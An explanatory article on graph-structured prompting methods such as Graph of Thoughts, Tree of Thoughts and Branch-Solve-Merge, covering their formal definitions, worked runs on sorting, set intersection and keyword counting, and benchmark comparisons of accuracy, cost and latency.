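# Graph-structured prompting: how Graph of Thoughts, Cumulative Reasoning and related methods branch, solve and merge a language model's intermediate steps

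## What is a graph of thoughts, and how does it differ from a chain or a tree?

Graph-structured prompting is a family of techniques for solving one problem with several calls to a language model. A small program splits the problem or tries several routes, sends each piece to the model, and feeds some of the replies into later calls. It can also merge the results of separate branches into one answer. Most of the basic methods date from 2023. The best known, Graph of Thoughts, represents each piece of text as a point and draws an arrow from it to any piece the model wrote using it.

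A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, continues text. Given a text, called the prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick involves chance, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Sending a prompt repeatedly and collecting the replies is called sampling. Prompts often open with worked examples, a few problems of the same type with their answers, and the model tends to follow the pattern. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, but further training, or fine-tuning, does.

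A "thought" in this literature is one unit of intermediate text on the way to an answer, such as an equation, a paragraph or a sorted list. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) deliberately leaves the size of a thought open. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a thought should be small enough for the model to produce several good and different candidates, but big enough for someone to judge whether it leads anywhere, so a whole book is too big and a single token is too small.

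### One puzzle, four ways to prompt

In the Game of 24, a player must make 24 from four numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with each number used exactly once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). In May 2023, when GPT-4 was the state of the art, Yao and colleagues compared four ways of prompting it on 100 fairly hard games.

With direct prompting (also called input-output prompting), the prompt holds the rules, five solved games and the new numbers, and the model has to write the finished expression straight away. GPT-4 solved 7.3% of the games this way.

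In chain-of-thought prompting, the worked examples include intermediate steps, so that the model writes steps of its own before it answers (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*). Researchers later found that a bare instruction such as "Let's think step by step" often has the same effect, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts. A good chain for the puzzle is: 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4, 10; then 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4, 6; then 4 × 6 = 24. Eight worked examples with steps were enough for Google's PaLM model to outperform a fine-tuned GPT-3 on grade-school word problems. On the Game of 24, though, chain of thought did worse than direct prompting, with a success rate of 4.0%. About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first equation. For example, if the model starts with 4 + 9 = 13, it is left with 10, 13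 and 13, which can't be combined to make 24, but it continues from there anyway.

Self-consistency samples many chains and counts their final answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, reasoned that correct chains, however different their steps, tend to end in the same place, while faulty ones scatter. So the method returns the most frequent answer, $\arg\max_a \#\{i : a_i = a\}$, where $a_i$ is the answer of chain $i$. With 40 samples this lifted PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. It did little for the puzzle: 9.0%, with 100 chains per game. Yao and colleagues also counted a game as solved if any one of the 100 chains was right, and on that count the figure was 49%. Correct solutions were often in the pile, then, but too rare to win a vote. (Voting has a further difficulty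 here, because the answer is an expression. Two chains can write the same product with its factors swapped, and a literal count treats those as different answers.)

Tree of Thoughts puts a search program around the model. For 4, 9, 10, 13 one call returns a list of possible first equations, say:

- 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4, 10
- 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 6, 9, 13
- 4 + 9 = 13, leaving 10, 13, 13

Further calls label each candidate "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", depending on whether the remaining numbers seem able to reach 24, and the program collects three labels for each. It keeps the five best candidates and repeats the process for the second and third equations. For crosswords, the researchers used a search that follows the most promising branch to its end and backs up when a score falls too low. GPT-4 solved 74% of the games when the program kept five candidates per round and 45% when it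 kept one, so a good part of the gain came from proposing several steps and checking them before going on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches the method with the same four numbers.

### What a merge adds

In that tree, two branches reach the same position. One computes 13 − 9 and then 10 − 4, the other does the same subtractions in reverse order, and both end up with a 4 and a 6. The program treats the branches as unrelated and never uses the fact that the two subtractions involve different numbers and could be done separately.

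A graph can use it. One call gets 13 and 9 and writes 13 − 9 = 4. Another gets 10 and 4 and writes 10 − 4 = 6. A last call receives both results and writes 4 × 6 = 24. (Someone has to know which numbers to pair, of course; there are three ways to do it, and many problems do not come apart so neatly.)

That last call is a merge. Besta and colleagues define a graph of thoughts as a set of points $V$, the thoughts, and a set of arrows $E$. An arrow from $t_1$ to $t_2$ means that the program gave the model $t_1$ as direct input for writing $t_2$. Merging thoughts $v_1, \dots, v_k$ adds one new point $v^+$ and the arrows $(v_1, v^+), \dots, (v_k, v^+)$, so a merge is a point with two or more incoming arrows. Besta and colleagues call this aggregation.

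Chains and trees are both special cases of a graph of thoughts. In a chain, each thought has at most one parent and one child. In a tree, a thought can have many children but still only one parent, and Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this limit in *Position* to distinguish trees from general graphs of thoughts. If a tree splits in two at each of three levels, it ends in eight final thoughts, and whichever one the program returns descends only from the root and two thoughts in between. The other eleven thoughts may have helped the program decide where to search, but their text never reaches the answer. A merge gives a thought more than one parent, so text from several branches can reach the answer.

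Three methods put this into practice between August and October 2023. In August, Besta and colleagues released Graph of Thoughts, a general framework in which the user specifies the splits, merges and repairs in advance. The same month, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models*, described a method that stores every step a checker has accepted and can use any combination of stored steps to produce the next one. In October, Saha, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*, had the model divide writing and judging tasks into parts, do the parts separately and combine the results. They called their method an instance of Graph-of-Thoughts prompting, restricted to one fixed program.

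### Cases that strain the definition

A merge takes in several thoughts and produces a new one. Majority voting does not do this, although Wang and colleagues say that self-consistency "aggregates" answers, the same word Besta and colleagues use for merging. The vote only counts the chains' answers and returns the most common one. A model can also read several thoughts at once without merging them. In the creative-writing task of Tree of Thoughts, the model compares five plans in a single prompt and votes for the best, so the output is still one of the five.

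Branch-Solve-Merge has a variant that is hard to classify. When the task is to judge which of two chatbot replies is better, the model scores both replies on several criteria, one per branch. In one version of the method, the model then reads all the scores and explanations and writes a verdict, which is plainly a merge. Another version just adds up the scores. The total is new, since no branch contained it, but no model read the branches to produce it, so this version isn't a merge under a strict reading of "given to the model as input". It seems more sensible to call it a merge done by ordinary code, because the total depends on every branch in the way a merged thought does and a vote's winner does not.

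If everything in the model's input counted as an incoming arrow, every chain would become a graph. When the model writes 4 × 6 = 24, for example, its input contains the question and both earlier equations, so this last step would have three incoming arrows. Besta and colleagues avoid this by drawing an arrow from a thought only when the prompt explicitly instructs the model to use it. This keeps chains, trees and graphs distinct, but the arrows record what the designer told the model to use, which may not match what influenced the output.

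The program can also refine a thought by returning it to the model with an instruction to improve it. Besta and colleagues draw this as an arrow from a point to itself, $(v, v)$, which makes the graph cyclic. Zhang and colleagues build a directed acyclic graph, in which no path of arrows leads back to its start, and they count that as an advantage because it rules out circular reasoning. The two approaches can be reconciled by making each revision its own point, with an arrow from the old version to the new, which turns the loop into a chain. Any record of a finished run can be acyclic in this sense, since no call can use text that does not exist yet, so only the plan for a run needs loops.

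### Three methods with one name

At least three works from 2023 carry nearly the same title, and all three use the abbreviation GoT.

The framework of Besta and colleagues is Graph of Thoughts, plural. It only prompts the model and leaves the weights alone.

Three months earlier, Yao, Li and Zhao (2023) had used the name "Graph-of-Thought" for a different method in *Beyond Chain-of-Thought, Effective Graph-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Their method uses standard language-processing tools to extract subject-verb-object triplets from the question, such as those linking "earthquake" through "earth" and "quake" to "ground" and "shake". It joins the triplets into a graph, encodes that graph with a second neural network, and mixes the result into a small T5 model, which the researchers fine-tuned for 100 epochs (full passes over the training data). The method scored 87.59% on ScienceQA,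 a set of school science questions with pictures, compared with 85.19% for the strongest comparable model. The points in this graph are fragments of the input text rather than steps the model produced, and nothing merges in the sense above. Besta and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because it relies on fine-tuning rather than prompting.

*Boosting Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models through a New Framework* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2023), subtitled "The Graph of Thought", also came out in August 2023, and its abstract uses the plural name "Graph of Thoughts". Its prompting method, for puzzles and equations, works backward from the goal. If the goal is to reach 24, for example, the model proposes what would be enough to reach it, then what would be enough to reach that, until it arrives at the given numbers. Some points are "AND-crossroads", which the program can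 pass only when every path into them holds up. The model tests each path with a chain of repeated yes-or-no checks. An AND-crossroad uses two or more earlier results to reach the next one, so this method does merge, although it otherwise has little in common with the framework of Besta and colleagues.

More methods have since used the name or a variation of it. *Large Language Models Meet Text-Attributed Graphs* (2025) lists GOT4Rec for product recommendation, Thought Graph for biology and ReX-GoT for dialogue questions. The points and arrows mean something different in each, so readers who see "GoT" in a results table have to check which work it refers to.

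### Sorting the methods

*Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024) offers the fullest classification. Maciej Besta is the first author of both this survey and the Graph of Thoughts paper, so its ranking of methods should be read with that in mind, but the categories are useful regardless. The survey defines a thought as a step in solving the task and sorts methods first by shape (chain, tree or graph). It then considers whether the structure fits inside one prompt or reply or spans many calls, whether the prompt spells it out or only implies it, and whether it is determined by the user beforehand, by the model during the run, or by both.

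| Method | Shape, according to the survey | Parents a thought can have |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | chain, inside one reply | one |
| Self-consistency | tree, one level deep | one |
| Tree of Thoughts | tree | one |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | double tree: splits, then rejoins | one, except at the merge |
| Cumulative Reasoning | directed acyclic graph | any number of accepted steps |
| Graph of Thoughts, Besta and colleagues | general graph | any number |
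| Graph of Thought, Lei and colleagues | general graph | several, at AND-crossroads |

Some methods fit awkwardly into the split between one prompt and many calls. The survey classes ResPrompt as a graph method, though it uses a single prompt. Its worked examples repeat a phrase from an early step in a later one, which links the two steps as an arrow would in a graph. The fine-tuning method of Yao, Li and Zhao uses a graph inside each call, but its two calls, one for the explanation and one for the answer, form a chain. The authors judge a graph unnecessary for purely sequential problems, where it adds overhead without much gain.

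A newer paper draws the line somewhere else. Macedo (2026), in *What makes prompts a graph*, observes that "graph" now has at least three meanings in this field: the shape of a model's thoughts on one problem, the shape that a conversation among several AI agents happens to take, and a diagram of prompts that an engineer writes and a program executes. Macedo wants to define the engineer's diagram, and sets four conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient:

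1. Someone can list the prompts and the links between them without running the system.
2. The structure can change without rewriting the prompts, and the prompts without changing the structure.
3. A program executes the graph.
4. The graph exists as an object outside any single run, so that people can inspect it, store versions of it or improve it.

LangGraph and DSPy, two widely used toolkits for building such systems, pass all four tests. Chain of thought fails the first because its steps are all inside one reply. Macedo writes that Graph of Thoughts arguably passes the first and third but fails the second, because its points are text generated by the model rather than written by an engineer.

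That verdict holds for the graph of thoughts, which records what the model produced. It is much less convincing for the framework's other graph, the graph of operations. The user of Graph of Thoughts writes this graph before a run starts, to plan which calls to make, in what order and on which results. A separate module holds the wording of the prompts. This separation seems to provide the independence that the second condition requires. Macedo mentions the plan but tests the graph of thoughts instead, and acknowledges that a single analyst did all the classifying, with no second rater.

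## How does Graph of Thoughts split a problem, solve the parts and merge them?

In Graph of Thoughts, the plan for solving a problem is called the graph of operations. For a sorting problem, the plan might be to split the list in two, sort each half five times, keep the best attempt at each half and merge the two. A program follows this plan, calling the language model at each step and storing the replies. Besta and colleagues describe the framework mathematically and implement it in software. They also print complete runs on small problems, including nearly every reply. These are short enough to check by hand, so a reader can see how much each step contributed.

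### The formal model

Formally, Graph of Thoughts has four components, $(G, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{R})$. $G=(V,E)$ is the graph of thoughts so far, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of permitted ways to change it. The evaluator $\mathcal{E}$ scores each thought, and the ranking function $\mathcal{R}$ selects the thoughts with the best scores.

A transformation takes the current graph and the language model, written $p_\theta$, and returns a new graph:

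$$V' = (V \cup V^+) \setminus V^-, \qquad E' = (E \cup E^+) \setminus E^-$$

Here $V^+$ and $E^+$ are the points and arrows the transformation adds, and $V^-$ and $E^-$ are the ones it deletes. A user might delete an unpromising line of work to save room in the prompt. Most transformations delete nothing, so the points and arrows they add are enough to define them.

| Transformation | Points added | Arrows added |
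|---|---|---|
| Generate, from one thought $v$ | $v_1^+, \dots, v_k^+$ | $(v, v_1^+), \dots, (v, v_k^+)$ |
| Merge, from thoughts $v_1, \dots, v_k$ | $v^+$ | $(v_1, v^+), \dots, (v_k, v^+)$ |
| Refine a thought $v$ | none | $(v, v)$ |

"Generate" covers two rather different jobs. The model can cut a list into halves, in which case one reply yields two thoughts and later steps need both. It can also sort the same half five times, and then later steps need only the best attempt. Both look the same in the graph, one point with several arrows leaving it, but the halves call for a merge and the repeated attempts call for a choice. (The framework can also merge several attempts at the same text, as it does with legal documents.)

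The refining loop is mostly theoretical. In the sorting plans that Besta and colleagues ran, the repair step is another generate operation that takes one faulty list and adds ten new lists, each with an arrow from the old one. In their later survey of prompting methods, they also draw a revised text as a new point.

The evaluator $\mathcal{E}(v, G, p_\theta)$ scores a thought $v$. It takes the whole graph $G$ as input because a score may depend on how the thought compares with others, and the model $p_\theta$ because the model may do the scoring. The ranking function $\mathcal{R}(G, p_\theta, h)$ usually returns the $h$ highest-scoring thoughts. In the sorting plans, $h$ is always 1.

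### The software

Graph of Thoughts has four modules. The prompter turns thoughts into a prompt. The parser extracts the useful part of a reply, such as the sorted list, and stores it as a "thought state". The scoring module checks a thought and gives it a score, using ordinary code, the model or a person. The controller runs the other three.

The controller follows the graph of operations, which stays fixed during the run and links each operation to the ones before and after it. The controller also maintains the graph reasoning state, a record of every thought so far, with its score and whether it passed its checks, and of which operations have finished. *Framework of Thoughts* (Fricke, Malberg and Groh, 2026), a newer framework that re-implements Graph of Thoughts, also separates the plan of operations still to come from the record of past thoughts. Unlike the original, it lets an operation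 rewrite the plan during a run.

Suppose the controller reaches the operation Aggregate(10), which means "merge ten times". It looks up the two sorted halves in the record and passes them to the prompter, which inserts them into a merge template. The model answers this prompt ten times. The parser extracts a list from each reply, and the controller adds ten new points to the record, each with arrows from both halves. The next operation, Score, gives each list a number, and KeepBestN(1) passes on the best one.

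To start a run, the user gives the controller a language model, a plan (the graph of operations), a prompter, a parser and a starting thought state. In Besta and colleagues' example code for sorting, the starting state contains the original list, an empty slot for the current list, a phase number and the name of the method. The same controller can also run a plain chain-of-thought baseline from a plan with a single generate operation. The user has to write everything specific to the problem, namely the prompt templates, parser, scorer and plan. Besta and colleagues wrote a separate plan for each length of list they sorted. Later methods have the model do part of this work.

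### Sorting 32 numbers

The sorting task uses lists of digits from 0 to 9, with repeats. The experiments ran on GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since overtaken. Beyond a certain length, it couldn't sort such lists reliably, because it lost track of how many times each digit occurred. The printed run starts from this list:

8, 7, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 0, 9, 4, 1, 0, 2, 5, 1, 0, 5, 6, 7, 1, 4, 5, 9, 4, 6, 2, 5, 8, 6, 2, 6

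The plan has four steps:

1. Split: one call asks the model to copy out the first 16 numbers and the last 16 as separate lists.
2. Sort: five calls sort the first half and five sort the second. The program scores each attempt and keeps the best one for each half.
3. Merge: ten calls combine the two kept halves into one list of 32, and the program keeps the best.
4. Repair: ten calls receive the original list and the merged list and try to fix the merged one. The program again keeps the best.

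That makes 31 calls but only five different prompts, because most calls repeat a prompt to try for a better reply. The sorting prompt includes three worked examples. The merging prompt has no examples but describes the textbook procedure for merging sorted lists (compare the first elements, move the smaller one to the output, repeat) and instructs the model to output only the finished list. The repair prompt states that the merged list is wrong and instructs the model to compare how many times each digit appears in the two lists.

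The scorer is a short piece of code. For an input $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and an output $b_1, \dots, b_m$, it computes an error score $X + Y$, where

$$X = \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \operatorname{sgn}\big(\max(b_i - b_{i+1}, 0)\big), \qquad Y = \sum_{d=0}^{9} \Big|\, \#\{p : b_p = d\} - \#\{q : a_q = d\} \,\Big|$$

$X$ is the number of places where a number is followed by a smaller one. $Y$ is the sum of the differences between how often each digit occurs in the output and in the input. A perfect output scores 0.

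The fourth merge attempt in the printed run makes a good example. Its numbers never go down, so $X = 0$. Its digit counts compare with the input's as follows:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Output | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

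The attempt lacks a 1 and a 9 and has a 6 too many, so $Y = 3$ and the error score is 3. These are the scores for the whole run, in the order in which the replies appear:

| Step | Error score of each reply | Score of the one kept |
|---|---|---|
| Split | correct | n/a |
| Sort first half | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Sort second half | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Merge | 2, 2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Repair | 4, 1, 6, 3, 10, 8, 2, 5, 8, 0 | 0 |

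The run ends with a correct list, thanks to the last of the ten repairs.

Longer lists are also split into parts of 16 numbers, so a list of 64 needs four parts and a list of 128 needs eight. The program merges neighboring parts in pairs until one list is left. In these longer plans, every merge has its own repair step, which takes five calls after each intermediate merge and ten after the last. A plan with $m$ parts needs $20m - 9$ calls, or 31, 71 and 151 for lists of 32, 64 and 128 numbers.

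### How much each step contributed

The result of this run depended mostly on selecting the best of several attempts. On each half, one attempt in five was right. If that were the model's true success rate, a single attempt at each half would get both right 4% of the time ($0.2^2$). Keeping the best of five attempts at each half raises this to about 45%, because each half then has a $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$ chance of at least one correct attempt. Similarly, a repair that works one time in ten works at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. Ten sorts and ten repairs are far too few to estimate these rates precisely, but the effect of selection is clearly large.

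A majority vote would have picked the wrong list for both halves, because four of the five attempts on each half were identical and wrong. Checking only the length wouldn't have been enough either. Three of the ten merges had the correct length of 32 numbers but contained two errors each, while the two best merges had 31 numbers.

The exact scorer avoids both mistakes, but its method more or less solves the problem. To compute $Y$, it counts each digit in the input. Those ten counts determine the sorted list (three 0s, then seven 1s, then three 2s, and so on), so a program that can score an attempt could also print the correct list. That's harmless in a demonstration, but we can learn little from the sorting runs about problems where no such scorer exists.

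Merging was the weakest step in this run. Both halves were sorted correctly before the merge, but all ten merges were wrong, and each dropped at least one of the seven 1s. Besta and colleagues write that combining partial results is usually easier than solving a large problem from scratch. The printed run doesn't include an attempt from scratch, but nothing in it suggests that merging was easier than sorting the halves. The sorts averaged 0.8 errors over 16 numbers and the merges 1.9 over 32, which is slightly worse per number. The prompt may be part of the reason, since it describes a step-by-step procedure but forbids the model to write out the steps.

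The error score is also surprisingly low for a list that nobody has merged. If the two correct halves are put end to end, all the digit counts match and the numbers go down only at the join, where a 9 meets a 0. The error score is therefore 1, equal to the best two of the ten merges and better than the other eight. Eight correct parts of 16 numbers laid end to end could score at most 7, since there are only seven joins. Fricke and colleagues measured an average of 12.7 errors when they ran the full plan on lists of 128, though some of those errors will have come from the sorted parts. Anyone who needs a sorted list would probably rather have one with a dozen digits missing or added than eight short lists in a row, but the formula gives the eight lists the better score.

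Eight of the ten repairs made the list worse, in one case raising the error score from 1 to 10. Six replies included a diagnosis of what was wrong with the merged list, and all six diagnoses were false. Even the successful repair came with a claim that the list lacked three 1s, one 3, one 4, two 5s and several other digits, when it lacked only one 1. However, the code for the 32-number plan, reproduced in *Chain-of-thought, tree-of-thought, and graph-of-thought*, a tutorial from the machine-learning software company Weights & Biases, ends by comparing the ten repaired lists with the unrepaired merge. If every repair is worse, the program returns the merge unchanged.

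Besta and colleagues advise splitting a problem until the model can usually solve each part with one prompt, perhaps with a few repairs. Parts of 16 numbers did not meet that standard here, since four in five attempts were wrong. The plan compensated by making more attempts and selecting among them.

Still, there is a general reason why splitting should help on long inputs. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a model's losses grow faster than the length of its input, and the losses on each fixed-size part stay below some constant, then splitting must do better beyond a certain length, even with a weaker model. Sorting does not fit the second condition well, because the constant must also cover the overhead of combining the parts, and the last merge has to write out the entire list, which is itself a long task.

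Moving calls from sorting to merging does not seem to solve the problem, though it ought to help if merging is the weak step. Fricke and colleagues had an optimizer tune the number of calls for lists of 128 without letting the cost rise. It cut the sorting attempts per part from 5 to 2, and raised the attempts per merge from 10 to 13 and the final repair rounds from 1 to 2. Errors fell only from 12.7 to 12.1.

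### Set intersection and keyword counting

Other tasks need other plans, and the difficulty can sit in a different step. In set intersection, the model has to find the numbers that two sets $A$ and $B$ have in common. The plan splits only $B$, and compares each part with the whole of $A$. This works because

$$A \cap (B_1 \cup B_2) = (A \cap B_1) \cup (A \cap B_2)$$

The two parts of $B$ share no numbers, so the partial results can't overlap, and the model can merge them by writing one after the other, as the merge prompt specifies. The plan has no repair step and takes 21 calls for sets of 32 numbers: one split, five attempts at each part and ten merges.

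In the printed run, the model got the first part right in two of five attempts and the second in one of five. The typical mistakes were listing a number twice (14, in three replies) and leaving out 3. All ten merges were correct, but one line of code can do the same operation without error. The scorer counts the numbers that don't belong in the result, the numbers missing from it and the duplicates, then adds the three counts. The first two counts require the true intersection, so once again the scorer needs the answer to choose among the model's attempts.

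In the keyword counting task, the model counts how often a text names each country. It splits the text into four passages, counts the countries in each passage ten times, and adds up the counts in three merges, with three attempts at each merge. The program checks whether each merged tally equals the sum of the two tallies that went into it. If it doesn't, the program asks the model to repair it, up to three times. Unlike the error score, this check doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

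The printed run is nearly the reverse of the sorting run. All nine merges were correct and needed no repair, but the earlier counting had errors because the model tended to miss repeat mentions. Argentina appears three times in the first passage, and none of the ten attempts counted more than two. In the second, all ten missed at least one mention of a country. Selecting the best attempt could not remove these errors, because every attempt at the two passages had one. The merges carried them forward, so the final tally was two short, one for Argentina and one for Italy.

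Counting is easier in shorter passages, but every call repeats the instructions and worked examples, so splitting the text into more passages uses more prompt tokens. Besta and colleagues found that this overhead became significant when they went from four passages to eight, and they reduced it by using shorter examples.

### Latency and volume

Besta and colleagues also make a theoretical case for merging, based on two quantities. The latency of a final thought is the number of arrows on the way to it. Its volume is the number of earlier thoughts that could have influenced it, meaning those with a path of arrows leading to it. Low latency means that few calls have to run one after another, and high volume means that the answer can draw on a lot of earlier work. For a fair comparison, each method gets the same total number of thoughts, $N$, and every thought takes the same time to write.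 In the table, $k$ is the branching factor, or the number of chains for self-consistency. The last two columns give an example for each method with ten thoughts in all.

| Method | Latency | Volume | Ten thoughts arranged as | Latency, volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | $N$ | $N$ | one chain | 9, 9 |
| Self-consistency | $N/k$ | $N/k$ | a starting thought, then three chains of three | 3, 3 |
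| Tree of Thoughts | $\log_k N$ | $O(\log_k N)$ | a binary tree, filled level by level | 3, 3 |
| Graph of Thoughts | $\log_k N$ | $N$ | layers of 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1 | 4, 9 |

In a chain, every thought contributes to the last one, but the thoughts have to come one at a time. Separate chains and trees are faster, but a final thought draws only on its own branch. The graph in this comparison joins a tree to its mirror image, so the problem splits into parts, the parts split again, and merges then combine everything into a single thought. In the small case, the answer is four arrows from the start (its latency) and all nine other thoughts can reach it (its volume). The advantage grows with size. Six rounds of splitting in two followed by six rounds of merging take 190 thoughts, with a latency of 12 and a volume of 189. A chain of 190 thoughts has the same volume but a latency of 189.

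Latency in this sense does correspond to waiting time, provided that the program runs independent calls in parallel. Fricke and colleagues timed the plan for 128 numbers at 259 seconds per list with the calls in sequence and 30 seconds with independent calls in parallel. But the number of arrows alone doesn't predict the waiting time. Their tree-of-thoughts plan has five calls in a row (one attempt and four rounds of repair) and took 39 seconds, while their graph plan has six (a split, a sort, three merges and a repair) and took 30. This is probably because thoughts differ in length. Every call in the tree outputs all 128 numbers, or 640 in total along the longest path. The graph's six calls output 128, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 128 numbers, or 496 in total. That is 78% of the tree's output, and the graph took 77% of the tree's time.

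The plans that Besta and colleagues ran fall short of the volume of $N$ in the table, which assumes that every thought goes into some merge. In the 32-number run, the final list descends from only four earlier replies: the split, the two kept halves and the kept merge. The program discarded the other 26 replies. For lists of 128, at most 22 of the 151 replies can contribute to the answer. The program could raise the volume by merging all the sorting attempts instead of choosing among them, but then the merge would receive eight wrong lists along with the two right ones.

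High volume also says little about how much a merge preserves, because it counts the thoughts that could have influenced the answer and ignores what happened to their content on the way. Xu and colleagues offer a way to measure that loss. They study long documents that a program cuts into chunks, and they divide the loss between three sources. Let $S$ be the score of an answer, $y^*$ the right answer, $\mathbf{a}^*$ the ideal results for the parts and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ the actual ones. Let $h$ be the merger in use and $h^*$ the best possible merger. Then

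$$\frac{S(h(\hat{\mathbf{a}}))}{S(y^*)} = \frac{S(h^*(\mathbf{a}^*))}{S(y^*)} \times \frac{S(h(\mathbf{a}^*))}{S(h^*(\mathbf{a}^*))} \times \frac{S(h(\hat{\mathbf{a}}))}{S(h(\mathbf{a}^*))}$$

The first factor on the right is below 1 if the split discards something the answer needs. The middle factor measures the errors the actual merge makes when the parts are solved perfectly, and the last factor measures the effect of errors in the parts.

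The printed runs lost accuracy at different steps. In the sorting run, the kept halves were correct and a perfect merge would have produced the right list, so all the loss before the repair step came from merging. If the score is the share of the 32 numbers without an error, the middle factor was 31/32, or 0.97, for the best merge and 0.94 on average. In the keyword run, all the loss came from the parts.

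An example adapted from Xu and colleagues shows a loss from the splitting itself, which neither run does. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, which is 2, and the program has cut the list into 1, 8, 9 and 2, 6, 7. If each call returns the second-smallest number in its own part, the merge receives 8 and 6 and cannot recover the 2. If each call returns its two smallest numbers, the merge receives 1 and 8 from one part and 2 and 6 from the other, so it can find the answer. Both versions have the same graph, latency and volume.

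## How much does Graph of Thoughts gain on sorting, set intersection and counting?

A single printed run doesn't show how often a plan succeeds, so Besta and colleagues ran each method on 100 inputs per task and compared errors and costs. On sorting, the graph plan did much better than its closest competitor on long lists but barely better on short ones.

### The 2023 experiments

The researchers used GPT-3.5 because their budget was limited. They also tried Llama-2, an open model, but it usually did worse and ran too slowly to produce enough samples. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 1.0. Plans that keep the best of five or ten attempts depend on the resulting variation. The sorting lists had 32, 64 or 128 digits. The set-intersection tasks used pairs of sets in the same three sizes, with 25% to 75% of their elements in common.

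Direct prompting and chain of thought were the cheap baselines. The main competitor was Tree of Thoughts, tested in two settings: a "wide tree" with a high branching factor $k$ and few levels $L$, and a "deep tree" with a lower $k$ and more levels. A sorting tree never splits the list. According to Fricke and colleagues, the model makes $k$ attempts at sorting all the numbers at the first level, and the best one is kept. At each further level, it makes $k$ attempts at correcting the list from the level before. A run therefore takes about $k \times L$ replies. The wide tree usually made somewhat fewer errors but cost much more. In keyword counting, for instance, it used 80 replies and cost $6, while the deep tree used 60 replies and cost only $3.

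Besta and colleagues chose the numbers of thoughts to make costs similar, but the match was only rough. The graph plan was always cheaper than the wide tree, but sometimes more expensive than the deep one. Direct prompting and chain of thought cost far less than the others, because the researchers saw no point in lengthening the chains when this didn't improve the answers. They also left self-consistency out of the plots because they judged that it added no relevant insight.

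### Sorting

These are the gains on sorting, measured by the median number of errors per list:

| List length | Baseline | Median error of the graph plan | Cost of the graph plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | deep tree | only negligibly lower | similar |
| 64 | deep tree | about 61% lower | similar |
| 64 | chain of thought | about 65% lower | much higher |
| 64 | direct prompting | about 83% lower | much higher |
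| 128 | deep tree | about 69% lower | similar |
| 128 | wide tree | about 62% lower | over 31% lower |

People usually quote the last figure, which the paper's abstract describes as a 62% increase in the quality of sorting. It is a fall in the median error count, not a 62% rise in the number of lists sorted correctly.

For 64 numbers, the deep tree's median error was about 2.6 times the graph plan's, chain of thought's was about 2.9 times and direct prompting's about 5.9 times. These ratios imply that the deep tree made only about 10% fewer errors than a single chain, despite its extra calls. The graph plan improved on the tree almost as much as on the chain, which suggests that splitting the list helped and that repeated attempts at the whole list did little good.

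Fricke and colleagues re-implemented the 128-number task in 2026, still with GPT-3.5, and found a smaller difference in errors than originally reported but a larger one in cost. Graph of Thoughts averaged 12.7 errors, 31% fewer than Tree of Thoughts' 18.4, at about a third of the price.

### Set intersection and keyword counting

For set intersection and counting, Besta and colleagues plot the results without stating percentages. They report the same ranking as for sorting, with Graph of Thoughts ahead of both tree methods and well ahead of the single-call methods.

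In *Tree of Problems*, Zebaze, Sagot and Bawden (2024) independently retested the published methods on 100 inputs per task with a later version of GPT-3.5. They counted only fully correct answers, and for Tree of Thoughts and Graph of Thoughts they reported the best accuracy they obtained. The last column is their own method, Tree of Problems.

| Task | Chain of thought | Tree of Thoughts | Graph of Thoughts | Tree of Problems |
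|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 32 numbers | 2% | 17% | 28% | 68% |
| Intersecting sets of 32 | 7% | 25% | 46% | 65% |
| Keyword counting | 0% | 0% | 26% | 31% |

Graph of Thoughts beat Tree of Thoughts on all three tasks, though it still got most of the answers wrong. Its lead is clear on set intersection and keyword counting, but the lead on sorting is small enough that it could be due to chance, which fits the negligible gain that Besta and colleagues saw at this length. In set intersection, the merge only has to append one list to another. In keyword counting, a method has to find every mention of every country in a fairly long text, and neither Chain of Thought nor Tree of Thoughts did this for any of the 100 texts.

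Tree of Problems did better still with a much simpler procedure. It splits a problem into smaller problems of the same type, solves each one once and merges the answers in pairs (or four at a time for sets), without scoring, repeated attempts or repairs. To sort 32 numbers, it splits them into four pieces of 8 and uses seven calls, not counting the splitting, with four to sort the pieces and three to merge them. The published Graph of Thoughts plan for this length uses pieces of 16 and takes 31 calls.

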